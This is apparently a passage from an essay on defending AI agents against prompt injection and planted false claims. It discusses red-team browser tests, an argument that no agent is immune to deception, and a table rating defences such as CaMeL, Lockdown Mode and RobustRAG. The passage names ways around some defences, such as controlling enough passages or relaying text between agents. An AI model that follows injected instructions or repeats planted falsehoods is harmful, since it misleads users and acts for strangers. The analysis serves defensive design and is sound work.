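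In its September browser test, Anthropic tested its newer models with attacks that red-teamers had developed against Opus 4.7. The 0% result therefore shows that auto mode stopped a strong set of existing attacks, but not how it would fare against someone who had practised on auto mode itself. Anthropic had called its July browser test "adaptive" but didn't explain how the attacks adapted.

### The argument about false claims

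All these success rates count an attack as successful when the agent follows an injected instruction. An agent that believed every fake review could still score 0%. The argument that nobody can make an agent immune to false claims has different premises:

1. An agent can't observe most of the things that users ask about, so it has to rely on what other people have written.
2. A false statement can look just like a true one in every respect that the agent is able to check.
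3. An agent that accepts such statements will sometimes accept a false one, while an agent that rejects them all will also lose the true ones.
4. Therefore, no agent that learns from other people's statements is immune to deception.

For example, suppose 100 web pages each give the release year of a different little-known antivirus program. Five of the years are wrong, and the agent has no way to tell which. If it trusts every page, it gives 95 correct answers and five wrong ones. It can be sure of avoiding all five errors only by declining to answer all 100 questions. Answering a random half would, on average, halve both the errors and the correct answers, so greater caution alone wouldn't make its answers more reliable.

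This argument doesn't depend on how language models work, so it would still apply to a future model with a separate channel for instructions, though the argument about instructions would not. OpenAI's comparison with scams fits false claims better than injected instructions, because people who open a stranger's letter may well believe a lie in it but don't usually confuse its demands with their own plans.

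The second premise is the easiest to weaken, because an agent can check more by doing more work. For example, it could compare the year in a review with an old copy of the vendor's website. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed that the planted pages looked coordinated, so they differed visibly from honest ones. The argument rules out immunity without setting a minimum error rate.

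A comparison with people supports this. The people in Shah and Ozgur's experiment also had to rely on what others had written, but one false article reduced their accuracy far less than it reduced GPT-5's. Agents therefore have much room to improve.

But people still lost some accuracy, so the comparison gives no reason to expect immunity. People would probably have less of an advantage on a topic where the only page is false, because they couldn't find a correction by searching.

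### Removed, bounded or made rare

People often confuse three results when they describe defences. A defence has *removed* an attack if the attack can't succeed whatever the attacker writes. It has *bounded* the attack if something other than the model's judgement limits what the attack can do. It has *made the attack rare* if the attack seldom succeeds in tests, with no guarantee about attacks outside them. Parameterised queries remove SQL injection wherever programmers use them, although David C recalls that safer habits spread only after a decade of breaches.

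| Defence | Injected instructions | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Made rare in some tests, but common again with a stronger attacker | No reduction shown |
| Probes and auto mode | Made rare in browser tests; probes alone only reduced them in the hardest coding test | Not designed for them |
| A planner that never reads web pages, as in CaMeL | Bounded: a page can't add steps to the plan, but can change the values it uses | No protection |
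| Taking a tool away, as in Lockdown Mode | Removed for actions that need the tool; wrong answers remain possible | The same |
| Answering from each passage separately, as in RobustRAG | Bounded, up to a fixed number of corrupted passages | The same |
| Prompts urging caution | No clear evidence of a benefit | Reduced for most models, but still common |
| Stored index | No measured reduction | No measured reduction |
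| Closed collection | Removed for text that strangers post on the web; insiders and imported documents remain | The same |

Each "removed" in the table applies to only one action or one route of attack. With any of these defences, an agent could still read something misleading and act on it or repeat it.

The bounds also hold only under certain conditions. An attacker can get past them by controlling enough passages, or if one agent passes the attacker's text to another as an instruction.

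"Made rare" is the least secure of the three, because a better attack can quickly make failures common again without any change to the model. It can still be enough when mistakes do little harm. An agent that gives the wrong opening hours once in a thousand visits is still useful, but a bank couldn't accept an agent that sent money to strangers that often.

David C recommends making this judgement before building the system. Developers should assume that an attacker may gain direct use of any tool the model can call, and then ask whether they could accept the worst result. David C also endorses a rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent reading a stranger's web page could then do only what the stranger could do. David C suggests that a system may not be a good use for a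 language model if it can't work within such limits and its owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.
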